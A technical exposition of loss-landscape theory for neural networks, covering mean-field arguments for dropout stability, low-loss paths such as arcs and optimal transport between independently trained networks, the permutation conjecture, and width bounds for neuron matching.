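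The two formulas are the same for a finite network. The second also applies to a smooth distribution, which represents a network with infinitely many neurons.

Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020), in *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, list two advantages of this form. First, all $m!$ orderings of a solution's neurons have the same distribution $\rho$. Second, the output is linear in $\rho$, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in $\rho$. Mixing two networks by taking some neurons from each, in any proportion, therefore never raises the loss above the higher of the two networks' losses. The straight line in weight space instead averages each neuron with the one in the same position in the other network, which creates neurons that neither network had.

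### Averages over many neurons

Suppose that, on some input $x$, the contributions $a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ of the $m$ neurons are independent and each has variance 1. The network's output is their average, so it has variance $1/m$. With 10,000 neurons, the output is typically within about 0.01 of its expected value.

Now keep a random half of the neurons and double their outgoing weights, so that the output becomes the average over that half. Let $A$ and $B$ be the averages over the half that stays and the half that goes. The original output was $(A+B)/2$, so the change is

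$$A-\frac{A+B}{2}=\frac{A-B}{2}.$$

Each half has 5,000 neurons, so $A$ and $B$ each have variance $1/5{,}000$. The change has variance $\frac14\left(\frac1{5{,}000}+\frac1{5{,}000}\right)=\frac1{10{,}000}$, so its typical size is 0.01. In general, its typical size is $1/\sqrt m$, regardless of the number of inputs.

By the same reasoning, if two separate networks each draw $m = 10{,}000$ neurons from the same distribution, their outputs typically differ by $\sqrt{2/m}$, or about 0.014, even though neurons at the same position in the two networks don't correspond to each other.

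### Why the agreement survives training

Once training begins, the neurons influence one another. With squared loss, one step of SGD changes neuron $i$ by

$$2s_k\,\big(y-f(x;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\big[a_i\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\big],$$

where $\theta_i=(a_i,w_i)$. Averaging over neurons would put a factor of $1/m$ in this gradient, and Shevchenko and Mondelli multiply the step by $m$ to cancel it, so that the neurons of a wide network still move a substantial distance.

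The other neurons appear in this formula only through the output $f(x;\theta)$. This is why two independent runs stay in agreement:

1. At the start, both networks draw their neurons from the same distribution, so their outputs differ by only about $1/\sqrt m$.
2. A neuron's next step depends on its own weights, the training example and the output. Because the outputs nearly agree, neurons with the same weights move in nearly the same way in both networks.
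3. The two neuron distributions were close before the step, so they are still close after it.
4. The new outputs are averages over these distributions. They nearly agree as well, and the argument applies again to the next step.

At infinite width, the output is exactly the integral over a distribution $\rho_t$ that evolves during training. How each neuron's weights change then depends only on their starting values and on $\rho_t$, so neurons that start independent stay independent. The proof pairs every real neuron with an ideal one that starts with the same weights but evolves as it would at infinite width. In the mean-field regime, the real neurons stay close to their ideal counterparts, which are independent of each other.

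A linear network with one input shows the steps in numbers. Let the output be $sx$ with $s=\frac1m\sum_i a_iw_i$, let the correct answer be $x$, and scale the inputs so that $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$. The loss is then $(1-s)^2$. Draw every $a_i$ and $w_i$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=2(1-s)\,w_i,\qquad\frac{dw_i}{dt}=2(1-s)\,a_i.$$

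Adding and subtracting these equations shows that $a_i+w_i$ grows at the relative rate $2(1-s)$, while $a_i-w_i$ shrinks at the same rate. The rate is the same for every neuron. By the end of training, each sum has grown by some factor $r$ and each difference has shrunk by the same factor. Since $4a_iw_i=(a_i+w_i)^2-(a_i-w_i)^2$, and both squares start with an average near 2, reaching $s=1$ requires

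$$\frac{2r^2-2/r^2}{4}=1.$$

The solution is $r^2=1+\sqrt2$, or $r\approx1.55$. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the starting averages differ from 2 by about 0.03, and the values of $r$ in two independent runs typically differ by about 1%.

The two trained networks therefore have almost the same neuron distribution, a normal distribution with variance $\sqrt2$ for each weight and covariance 1 between a neuron's two weights. The networks' weight vectors are still almost at right angles, because each neuron in one run is unrelated to the neuron with the same index in the other. The contributions $a_iw_i$ now have variance 3, so keeping a random half of the neurons changes $s$ by about $\sqrt{3/m}=0.017$ and raises the loss from 0 to about 0.0003.

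### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Shevchenko and Mondelli turns this argument into a bound for networks with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation. With probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, a path of seven line segments joins two SGD solutions, and its barrier above the higher end is at most

$$K e^{KT^3}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log m}+z}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\Big(\sqrt{D+\log m}+z\Big)\right).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

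- $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, and $D$ is the number of incoming weights of each neuron.
- $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $T=k\alpha$ is the training time after $k$ steps. If the two runs differ in length, $T$ is the longer time.
- $z$ sets the level of confidence. With $z=2$, the probability is at least 98%.
- $K$ is a constant that depends on the assumptions about the data, activation, step sizes and starting weights, but not on $m$, $D$ or $T$.

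Apart from the confidence terms, the barrier is of order $\sqrt{\log m/m}$ plus a term from the step size, both multiplied by a factor that grows very quickly with training time. The loss is the expected loss on new data, and training uses each example only once.

The proof first shows that the trained network is dropout stable, then applies the path built from two half-size networks. To compare the full network with a half-size one, it adds up three gaps in loss. The first is between the full network and the infinite-width limit, the second is between the half-size network and the corresponding half of the ideal neurons, and the third is between that half and the limit. The third gap is small by a standard inequality, because the ideal neurons are independent and replacing any one of them changes the loss by at most order $1/m$.

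If the network keeps $M$ neurons, chosen independently of training, $M$ replaces $m$ in the first term, so the loss depends on how many neurons remain and hardly at all on how many were removed.

The theorem relies only on the resemblance between two halves of the same network, so the two solutions may be trained on different examples, for different numbers of steps, and even from different starting distributions.

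The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. If one pass through the 60,000 images of MNIST gives a training time of $T=1$, then $\alpha=1/60{,}000$. With 784 inputs and 12,800 neurons, $\sqrt{\log m/m}$ is about 0.03, but the step-size term is about 0.12, and adding neurons cannot reduce it. The bound also multiplies both terms by $Ke^K$. Doubling the training time to $T=2$ multiplies the bound by $e^{7K}$. Even with $K=1$, that is a factor of about 1,100, and offsetting it would take over a million times as many neurons. The theorem explains why the barrier vanishes as width grows and steps shrink, but it doesn't predict the barrier of any particular network.

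### Several hidden layers

Shevchenko and Mondelli also prove a version for at least three hidden layers of $m$ neurons each. The barrier is then at most

$$K(T,L)\left(\frac{\sqrt{d+\log m}+z}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt\alpha\,\Big(\sqrt{d+\log m}+z\Big)\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $d$ is the largest dimension in the set-up, usually that of the input. The number of neurons must therefore be much larger than $d$, whereas with one hidden layer the width term doesn't depend on the input dimension at all.

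In this version, SGD trains only the middle layers. The first and last layers keep their random starting weights and act as random features, which are fixed random functions that the middle layers learn to combine. The proof needs this restriction because it can't handle weights whose gradients shrink at different rates. Gradients shrink like $1/m^2$ for the $m^2$ weights between two wide layers, but like $1/m$ for the weights of the first and last layers. Shevchenko and Mondelli expect that a better analysis could remove both this restriction and the requirement of at least three hidden layers.

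### Removing half the neurons in practice

Shevchenko and Mondelli's experiments go well beyond the conditions of their theorems. They trained every layer, used ReLU activations and cross-entropy loss, and made many passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, they used a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, to turn each image into 8,192 numbers, and fed in those numbers instead of the raw images.

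They removed the second half of the neurons in every layer and rescaled the rest. In networks with 3,200 neurons per layer, this raised the error from under 2% to about 3% on MNIST, and from under 14% to under 16% on CIFAR-10. At 12,800 neurons per layer, the increases were:

| Network | Dataset | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 0.35 percentage points |
| Two hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 1 percentage point |
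| Three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 3.6 percentage points |

As width grew, the change in loss fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot, as expected for a power law. The change depended only mildly on training time, so the factor $e^{KT^3}$ looks far too pessimistic. The bound for deeper networks is also too loose, since $\sqrt{d/m}$ alone is 0.8 with 8,192 inputs and 12,800 neurons.

In another test, one network's initial weights came from a distribution with two peaks and the other's from a distribution with one. Histograms after training showed that the two solutions were not reorderings of each other. The error still stayed roughly constant along the path between them, and it never exceeded the error at the ends by more than the increase caused by dropping half the neurons. A low-loss path therefore doesn't require the two networks to have similar neurons, although matching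 methods rely on that similarity.

### Lines and arcs

Two training runs from the same starting distribution end with similar neuron distributions, and Anokhin and Yarotsky use this to look for simpler paths. If every network along a path has the same neuron distribution as the two ends, they all produce nearly the same output.

The straight line fails this test. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the weights of the neurons at the same position in the two networks. They are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A fraction $t$ of the way along the line, the neuron is $(1-t)X+tY$. The covariance between $X$ and $Y$ is zero, so the neuron's own covariance is

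$$(1-t)^2\Sigma+t^2\Sigma=\big((1-t)^2+t^2\big)\Sigma.$$

At the midpoint this is $\Sigma/2$, the same shrinkage that Tian and colleagues correct by rescaling each layer. Anokhin and Yarotsky instead replace the line with an arc:

$$\psi(t)=\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi t}{2}\Big)X+\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi t}{2}\Big)Y.$$

The arc starts at $X$ and ends at $Y$, and its covariance is $\left(\cos^2\frac{\pi t}{2}+\sin^2\frac{\pi t}{2}\right)\Sigma=\Sigma$ throughout. If $X$ and $Y$ are normal, so is any weighted sum of them. The mean and covariance determine a normal distribution, so the neuron distribution stays exactly the same along the arc. When the mean isn't zero, the arc is centered on the mean instead of the origin.

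In the linear network with one input, the trained neurons are normally distributed, so we can work out the loss on both paths. Let $c=\frac1m\sum_i(a_iw_i'+a_i'w_i)$, where the primes mark the second network. This term has mean zero and a typical size of $\sqrt{6/m}$, or 0.024 for 10,000 neurons. On the line, the slope of the output is $(1-t)^2+t^2+t(1-t)c$, which is close to ½ at the midpoint and gives a loss of about ¼. On the arc, the slope is $1+c\sin\frac{\pi t}{2}\cos\frac{\pi t}{2}$. The loss at its midpoint averages $1.5/m$, or 0.00015 for 10,000 neurons, so the arc removes almost the whole barrier without any matching or training.

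For other distributions, the arc keeps the covariance but can change the distribution's shape. If a weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the midpoint of the arc is $(X+Y)/\sqrt2$. Half of the neurons have a weight of zero there, and the rest have $\pm\sqrt2$. The variance is still 1, but neither zero nor $\pm\sqrt2$ occurs at either end of the arc.

Training with a nonlinear activation can make normally distributed weights non-normal, so whether the arc works must be tested empirically. Yao and colleagues found that the weights of independently trained networks with the same settings have nearly equal variances in each layer and means close to zero. That supports the arc's assumptions about the mean and overall scale, but it doesn't show that a neuron's weights are jointly normal.

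### Transporting neurons

Optimal transport, a more flexible method, pairs each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Each neuron then moves in a straight line to its partner. This produces a reordered copy of the second network, and a further stage swaps pairs of neurons until the order is right. Anokhin and Yarotsky point out that each of the $m$ neurons contributes only about $1/m$ of the output, so the output barely changes while two of them swap places. A wide network therefore does not need the idle neuron that an exact swap requires, but the number of segments in the path is proportional to the network's width.

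They also tried refitting the outgoing weights as the incoming weights moved along a line, an arc or a transport path. At several points on the path, they used least squares to match the original output on the training images as closely as possible. In deeper networks they replaced one layer at a time and refitted the layer above it. The refitting resembles the retraining in Nguyen and colleagues' construction, and its success depends on the data as well as on the neuron distribution.

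The table gives the lowest training accuracy along each path on CIFAR-10, averaged over several pairs of networks. The first network has 2,000 hidden neurons, and the second has hidden layers of 6,144 and 2,000. VGG-16 has no batch normalisation.

| Path | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 32% | 31% | 10% |
| Arc | 50% | 46% | 10% |
| Optimal transport | 66% | 82% | 75% |
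| Line with refitting | 53% | 61% | 94% |
| Arc with refitting | 59% | 71% | 95% |
| Transport with refitting | 67% | 88% | 97% |
| Trained chain with one bend | 69% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Ends | 71% | 95% | 99.99% |

With one hidden layer, transport comes within five points of the two endpoint networks without using the training data, so the networks must have similar collections of neurons. The evidence for the arc is weaker. It scored 41% on test images against 39% for the line, and the line oddly scored higher on test images than on training images. With two hidden layers, the arc clearly beat the line on both training and test images.

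Shrinkage alone also can't explain the line's low accuracy. If the neurons were normally distributed with mean zero, the midpoint would have the same distribution as $X/\sqrt2$. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, dividing both the incoming and the outgoing weights by $\sqrt2$ halves every class score, which changes the loss but not which class scores highest. The fall in accuracy from 71% to 32% must therefore come from neurons that are not normally distributed or not centred on zero, or from cross terms that don't average out at this width.

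Much wider networks come closer to pure shrinkage. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of independently trained networks without matching their neurons. In wide networks, the output of layer $\ell$ at the midpoint was nearly proportional to the sum of the two original outputs, which fits their formula

$$f_\ell\Big(x;\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\Big)\approx\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{\ell}\big(f_\ell(x;\theta_A)+f_\ell(x;\theta_B)\big).$$

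For two layers of weights and equal outputs, this gives the same factor of ½ as in the linear example. For a VGG-11 network with 16 times its usual width, accuracy was only 1.3 points lower at the midpoint than at the ends. The loss still rose, because the smaller class scores made the predictions less confident. When Ito and colleagues multiplied the scores by a suitable constant, they measured a barrier of 0.07 above the interpolated loss.

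They found that the effect depends not only on width but also on weight matrices in which a few directions dominate, and that it disappeared when they weakened the weight decay. The straight line is also not strictly a low-loss path here, because the rescaling also changes the network.

Adding neurons barely narrowed the accuracy gap between the transport path and its ends in the range that Anokhin and Yarotsky tested. On test images, the path's lowest accuracy was 2.7 points below the ends with 100 neurons and 2.6 points below with 2,000. This is likely because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, and in so many dimensions even a neuron's best match can be far away. The networks' outputs are averages over all the neurons, and these agree closely with far fewer neurons than it takes for individual neurons to match closely.

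On VGG-16, the line and the arc reach only 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Transport without refitting averages 75%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points, and its error varies most at the 12th layer. A neuron's incoming weights in a later layer apply to particular neurons in the layer below, which differ between the two networks. Two later layers can therefore have weights with the same overall statistics and still not be interchangeable. Refitting restores the connection between the layers, so even the straight line then reaches 94%.

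Refitting restores the old output only approximately when there are more training images than neurons. In the network with two hidden layers, accuracy fell much further during the refitting of the 2,000-neuron layer than of the 6,144-neuron layer. A layer with as many neurons as images could reproduce the old output exactly if its outputs on the images were linearly independent.

### When the assumptions fail

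**Fresh data.** Theorem 1 assumes that each new example is independent of the current weights. This is no longer true on a second pass through a dataset, and the training loss can then fall far below the expected loss. Two networks trained on the same dataset can still follow the same infinite-width limit, because the limit can be defined for that dataset. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, prove a result that covers gradient descent that reuses a finite training set. When they compare the network with the limit for unlimited data, they add an error term that shrinks as the number of examples grows.

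**Small steps.** SGD updates all the neurons on the same example at every step. An unusual example therefore gives them a shared error, which averaging over more neurons doesn't cancel. Only smaller steps reduce it, by spreading the training over more examples. This is why the step-size term in Theorem 1 remains even at infinite width. The term vanishes when $\alpha$ is much smaller than $1/(D+\log m)$.

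**Limited training time.** A small error in the output disturbs every neuron, and the disturbed neurons then change the output further. If $e(t)$ is the largest distance between a real neuron and its ideal partner, the usual proof shows that

$$\frac{de}{dt}\le Ce+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e(t)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{C}\big(e^{Ct}-1\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$ and $C$ is the fastest rate at which any error can grow. With $C=1$ and $t=10$, the error can reach 22,000 times $\varepsilon$. Keeping it below 1 could then take about 500 million neurons.

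This calculation applies the worst rate to every neuron at every moment. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) instead tracks how errors grow for each neuron. It covers targets that a small set of teacher neurons can compute, and assumes that the loss pulls nearby neurons towards a teacher neuron, that an error in one neuron has little effect on the others on average, and that the teacher neurons are arranged symmetrically. Under these assumptions, the Wasserstein distance between the real and ideal neuron distributions (the least average distance that neurons must move to turn one into the other) grows only polynomially with training time.

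Polynomial growth can still be very fast. In the main example, the target depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional input, and the learning time grows as a power of $d$. The theorem requires at least $d^{52}$ neurons in the easiest case it covers.

Glasgow and Bruna remove the limit on training time under a different condition. The rate at which errors can grow is at most proportional to $\sqrt{L_t}$, where $L_t$ is the amount by which the loss of the infinitely wide network exceeds its minimum at time $t$. As the network learns, the amplification dies away, and over the whole of training it is at most

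$$\exp\!\Big(C\int_0^\infty\sqrt{L_t}\,dt\Big).$$

The integral is finite if the loss falls faster than $1/t^2$. If the loss falls like $t^{-c}$ with $c$ between 2 and 6, the squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks is at most of order $m^{-c/6}$ at all times, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the input dimension. With faster decay, the bound is of order $1/m$. Glasgow and Bruna acknowledge that training doesn't converge this quickly on many tasks.

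Their result concerns outputs, because the neurons themselves may keep drifting in directions that hardly affect the output. Accurate outputs alone don't guarantee dropout stability, since errors in one half of the neurons could cancel errors in the other, making the full network accurate but not each half. In the proof, however, the typical distance between a neuron and its ideal partner grows only about as fast as $t/\sqrt m$ up to a time of order $m^{1/6}$. Until then, a random half should also stay close to the limit, so the dropout argument appears to extend well beyond the short times that Theorem 1 can usefully cover.

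**Smooth, bounded activations.** Theorem 1 requires a bounded activation whose slope changes gradually, such as the sigmoid. If a neuron's contribution had no bound, a few large neurons could dominate the average. Shevchenko and Mondelli relax this condition when the inputs, the starting weights and the error at each step are all bounded. The weights then can't exceed a fixed size within time $T$, so the activation stays bounded too. Their result has an unspecified constant $K(T)$ in place of $Ke^{KT^3}$.

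This extension still excludes ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Two neurons with almost the same incoming weights can fall on opposite sides of the jump for the same example, so that only one of them responds to it. The problem is worst for neurons with weights near zero, where a tiny change can reverse the direction of the weight vector. Glasgow and Bruna allow a smoothed ReLU but not the ordinary one, and *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) also replaces ReLU with a bounded, smoothed version before applying mean-field results. Since the experiments on dropping neurons used ordinary ReLU, its exclusion looks like a limitation of the proofs.

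**Independent neurons.** With one hidden layer, each ideal neuron evolves separately from the others. In a deeper network, all the weights between two hidden layers that enter the same neuron receive the same error signal from above, and all those that leave the same neuron receive the same input from below. Weights that share a neuron therefore remain dependent even at infinite width, so the simple law of large numbers does not apply to them as a group.

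The multilayer theorem of Shevchenko and Mondelli avoids this problem by bounding the largest distance between any real weight and its ideal partner. An average bound would not be enough, because removing neurons leaves a particular subnetwork, and the errors could be concentrated there. Their proof depends on the first and last layers being fixed, and this dependence introduces the factor of $d$. The 2025 and 2026 results on longer training cover only one hidden layer, and Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether their methods extend to ResNets and transformers.

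## The theory of straight paths between networks with matched neurons

Independent training runs can produce almost the same neurons in a different order, so matching the neurons may bring two solutions close enough for a straight low-loss path to connect them. Researchers have proved that this works in special cases and shown how wide the networks have to be.

### The permutation conjecture

Informally, the 2021 conjecture of Entezari and colleagues is that most SGD solutions of a sufficiently wide network belong to a set $S$ whose members can each have their neurons reordered so that the straight line between any two of them has no loss barrier. This is the strong form of the conjecture, in which each network keeps the same order in every pairing.

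The formal version in the same paper instead reorders only one of the two networks, and the new order cannot depend on the other. Each solution $\theta_A$ in $S$ then has a single reordered copy $\theta_A'$ with low-loss straight lines to every $\theta_B$ in $S$. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* points out that, because $\theta_A$ is itself in $S$, two low-loss straight segments, from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_A'$ and on to $\theta_B$, join the original solutions without any matching.

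Permutation symmetry makes the consequence stronger. If we undo the reordering at both ends of the line from $\theta_A'$ to $\theta_B$, we get a line with the same losses from $\theta_A$ to a reordered copy of $\theta_B$. SGD is as likely to reach that copy as $\theta_B$, so $\theta_A$ would have a low-loss straight line to almost every SGD solution, and matching neurons would be unnecessary. The paper's measurements contradict this for most of the networks tested, so the informal version states the conjecture better.

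The table gives some of these measurements, made without matching neurons. Each barrier is how far the share of misclassified training images rises above the interpolated value. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 1,024 neurons | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
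| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The midpoint between two deep networks is about as bad as guessing, which gives an error of 0.90 with ten classes and 0.99 with a hundred. In the shallow networks, the barrier rose with width, peaked near the size at which the network could just fit the training data, and then fell. Adding layers of 1,024 neurons raised the barrier quickly.

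Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing to look for good neuron orders. This search swaps neurons at random and keeps the swaps that lower the barrier, along with some that raise it, but fewer of those as the search goes on. For MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the barrier was 0.27 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50,000 steps, which took about 10,000 seconds, and it was still falling. Reordering five networks at once barely lowered the barriers between them. Reordering one network to fit another worked much better on MNIST and SVHN, and nearly removed the barrier for MNIST networks with one, two or four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The search did not help VGG-16 or ResNet-18.

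Because the search was so weak, most of the evidence is indirect. Using more than 3,000 trained networks, the paper compares pairs of independent solutions with pairs of random reorderings of one solution. Two reorderings of the same solution can always be matched perfectly, which removes the barrier between them. Both kinds of pair had similar barriers across widths, depths and datasets, before and after the search. The paper presents this as strong support for the conjecture.

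The similarity between barriers for independently trained networks and barriers for reordered copies of one network is weaker support for the theory than it looks. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, both kinds of pair had barriers near the level of guessing, and the search for a matching order failed even on reordered copies of the same network. For wide networks with one hidden layer, mean-field theory already predicts similar barriers before matching, because in both kinds of pair the straight path averages almost independent neurons from nearly the same distribution. The similarity is therefore evidence that independent runs have similar neuron distributions. A low-loss straight path also requires that most neurons in one network have a close match in the other, and two samples from the same distribution can contain few close matches.

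### Random networks and the lazy regime

The theorem in the same paper concerns networks before training. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs. Each incoming weight is a random number between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, and each outgoing weight is between $-1/\sqrt m$ and $1/\sqrt m$. For any given input of length $\sqrt d$, some reordering of the second network keeps the output along the line close to the interpolated output, with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

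$$m^{-1/(2d+4)}.$$

The proof constructs the reordering:

1. Divide the space of possible incoming weights into small cubes of side $r$.
2. Within each cube, pair neurons of the first network with neurons of the second. No weight then differs by more than $r$ between partners.
3. The two networks rarely have the same number of neurons in a cube, so some neurons are left over. Pair these at random.
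4. Bound the error in the output. The outgoing weights have random signs, so the errors of different neurons partly cancel. What remains is of order $\sqrt{r^2d+q}$, where $q$ is the share of neurons left over.

Smaller cubes bring paired neurons closer together but leave more neurons unpaired, and the best trade-off between these effects gives the exponent. The pairing doesn't use the outgoing weights, which don't need to match because the output is linear in them.

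Halving this bound takes $2^{2d+4}$ times as many neurons. That is about 17 million times as many for ten inputs and about $10^{473}$ times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Entezari and colleagues suggest that a more involved proof could extend the theorem to the lazy regime, but they don't attempt one. In this regime, a very wide network fits the data while its weights barely move. If each of $m$ neurons has outgoing weights of about $1/\sqrt m$ and shifts its incoming weights by about $1/\sqrt m$, its contribution to the output changes by about $1/m$. If these changes all move the output in the needed direction, they change it by about 1 in total. As $m$ grows, each neuron's shift approaches zero, so neurons that are close before training remain close afterwards.

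The pairing in the proof would still fail, because training shifts a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight $a_i$. The effect of this shift on the output is therefore proportional to $a_i^2$. If the neuron's partner has an unrelated outgoing weight $b_i$, the effect at the midpoint is proportional to $\big(\tfrac{a_i+b_i}{2}\big)^2$, which on average is only half as large. The midpoint would lose half of what the network had learned through its incoming weights, so a proof for the lazy regime would have to match the outgoing weights too.

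There is some evidence that the starting weights already determine a good order for the neurons. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) matched the neurons of two trained networks and applied the same reordering to the networks' untrained starting weights. Networks on the straight path between the two reordered starting points did better than guessing.

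### Matching neurons by distance

Simulated annealing searches for the order with the lowest barrier. A much easier problem is to find the order that brings the weights closest together. For one hidden layer, this means choosing the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the average squared distance between partners:

$$D=\min_\pi\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|w_i^A-w_{\pi(i)}^B\big\|^2.$$

Matching $m$ neurons in one network to $m$ neurons in another so that their weights are as close as possible is an assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in about $m^3$ steps. Suppose each neuron has a single weight, with values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in network A and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 in network B. The average squared distance between neurons paired in this order is 0.22. Reordering B as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 reduces it to 0.01.

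The linear network with one input shows why close partners help. Its output is $sx$, where $s$ is the average of $a_iw_i$ over the neurons, and its loss is $(1-s)^2$. Averaging a neuron $(a,w)$ with its partner $(a',w')$ gives

$$\frac{a+a'}2\cdot\frac{w+w'}2=\frac{aw+a'w'}2-\frac{(a-a')(w-w')}4.$$

For two solutions with zero loss, the first term on the right averages to 1 over all the neurons. The second term is an error that depends only on how far apart the partners are. If $D$ now includes both weights of each neuron, the average error is at most $D/8$, so the loss at the midpoint is at most $D^2/64$, which is below 0.0002 when $D=0.1$. With partners chosen at random, the average error is about ½, which gives the loss of ¼ found earlier.

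A similar argument works for ReLU. Its slope is never more than 1, so for partners with incoming weights $w$ and $w'$,

$$\big|\mathrm{ReLU}\big(((1-t)w+tw')\cdot x\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)\big|\le t\,\|w'-w\|\,\|x\|.$$

When matched neurons are close, each hidden neuron gives nearly the same output all along the straight path between the two networks. Only the outgoing weights change noticeably, and the network's output is linear in them, so that output stays close to $(1-t)f_A+tf_B$. If the loss is convex in the network's output, the loss along the path hardly rises above the linear interpolation of the two networks' losses.

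### How close the best partners are

Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, estimate $D$ using the version of the Wasserstein distance that takes the square root of the average squared distance. Optimal transport can split a neuron's share among several destinations, which matching does not allow. By a theorem of Birkhoff, splitting never lowers the average squared distance when both networks have the same number of equally weighted neurons, so $D$ is exactly the squared Wasserstein distance between the two neuron distributions.

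Suppose that the neurons of both networks are drawn independently from the same distribution $\rho$. As $m$ grows, each network's sample approaches $\rho$, so the two samples approach each other. The speed depends on the dimension $n$, the number of weights that the matching compares. Filling an $n$-dimensional region with points a distance $r$ apart takes about $r^{-n}$ points. With $m$ neurons, matched neurons are therefore about $m^{-1/n}$ apart, and $D$ is of order $m^{-2/n}$. Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound of this order for bounded distributions with $n\ge5$. For normal distributions, the bound includes a factor of $\log m$.

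Their Theorem 5.3 shows that no pairing can do better. It measures the difference between partners' weighted sums on the same input. If the weights don't concentrate on a lower-dimensional set and the inputs vary in all $n$ directions, the mean squared difference under the best pairing is at least

$$F_0\Big(\frac1m\Big)^{2/n},$$

where $F_0$ doesn't depend on $m$. Halving this bound takes $2^{n/2}$ times as many neurons:

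| Dimensions $n$ | Factor by which $m$ must grow |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32 |
| 100 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 784 | about $10^{118}$ |

This limits how well neurons can match, but the loss barrier may fall faster. In the linear network, the bound on the loss is proportional to $D^2$. If a barrier shrinks at that rate, halving it takes $2^{n/4}$ times as many neurons, or about 34 million times as many for $n=100$. $F_0$ can also be tiny, because it depends on the direction in which the inputs vary least. Some pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, so large differences in the weights on those pixels hardly change the network's output.

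### Trained networks with one hidden layer

Theorem 3.1 of Ferbach and colleagues proves straight-line connectivity after matching for networks trained by SGD in the mean-field regime. The two networks are initialized from the same distribution and trained independently for the same length of time. For any tolerance and confidence level, if the networks are wide enough and the SGD steps small enough, the second network's neurons can be reordered so that, for almost every input, the output at every point on the line is within that tolerance of the corresponding weighted average of the two networks' outputs. With squared loss, the barrier above the corresponding weighted average of their losses can also be made as small as desired.

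The proof starts by comparing each network's neurons with independent ideal neurons, as Shevchenko and Mondelli do. Both sets of ideal neurons are sampled from the same distribution, so by the Wasserstein argument, neurons in one set have close partners in the other when the networks are wide enough.

Matching neurons requires far more width than keeping them nearly independent. A neuron with 784 inputs and one outgoing weight has 785 weights, so the width term in the matching bound is $m^{-1/785}$. For $m = 12{,}800$ neurons, this term is 0.99, barely below its value of 1 for a single neuron. The width term in Shevchenko and Mondelli's bound is about 0.03 at the same width, ignoring constants.

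Most of the restrictions of mean-field theory also apply to the theorem, although Ferbach and colleagues note that the activation need not be bounded if it stays small on a large enough region. They also cover SGD with added noise and a penalty on large weights, under stronger smoothness assumptions.

### Deep networks with independent weights

Ferbach and colleagues match the layers of a deep network one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input. After matching a layer, they rearrange the next layer's incoming weights to fit the new order, then match that next layer's neurons.

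Every hidden neuron adds a dimension to the matching problem in the next layer. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, each neuron in the next layer has 1,000 incoming weights to match. Widening a layer therefore improves the matching of its own neurons but makes the next layer's neurons harder to match.

The proof reduces the required width by treating a wide layer as a much smaller number of groups of nearly identical neurons. All neurons in a group send almost the same signal, so for each neuron in the next layer, only the sum of its weights on the group matters. The number of dimensions is then the number of groups, which can stay fixed as the layer widens. Without this step, each layer would have to be exponentially wider than the one below it, and the theorem could not cover networks whose hidden layers all have the same width.

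Theorem 5.2 applies the method to networks whose weights are independent normal random numbers, with at least five inputs. If $\tilde m_\ell$ is the minimum width of hidden layer $\ell$ and $\tilde m_0$ is the number of inputs, the requirement is

$$\tilde m_\ell=\tilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\Big(\frac{T_\ell}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\tilde m_{\ell-1}}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the accuracy, $T_\ell$ depends only on the layer and the total depth, and $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ hides logarithmic factors. Each layer's minimum width becomes the exponent for the next. Suppose that there are ten inputs and $T_\ell/\varepsilon=2$. Ignoring the hidden factors, the first hidden layer needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ neurons, and the second needs $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$.

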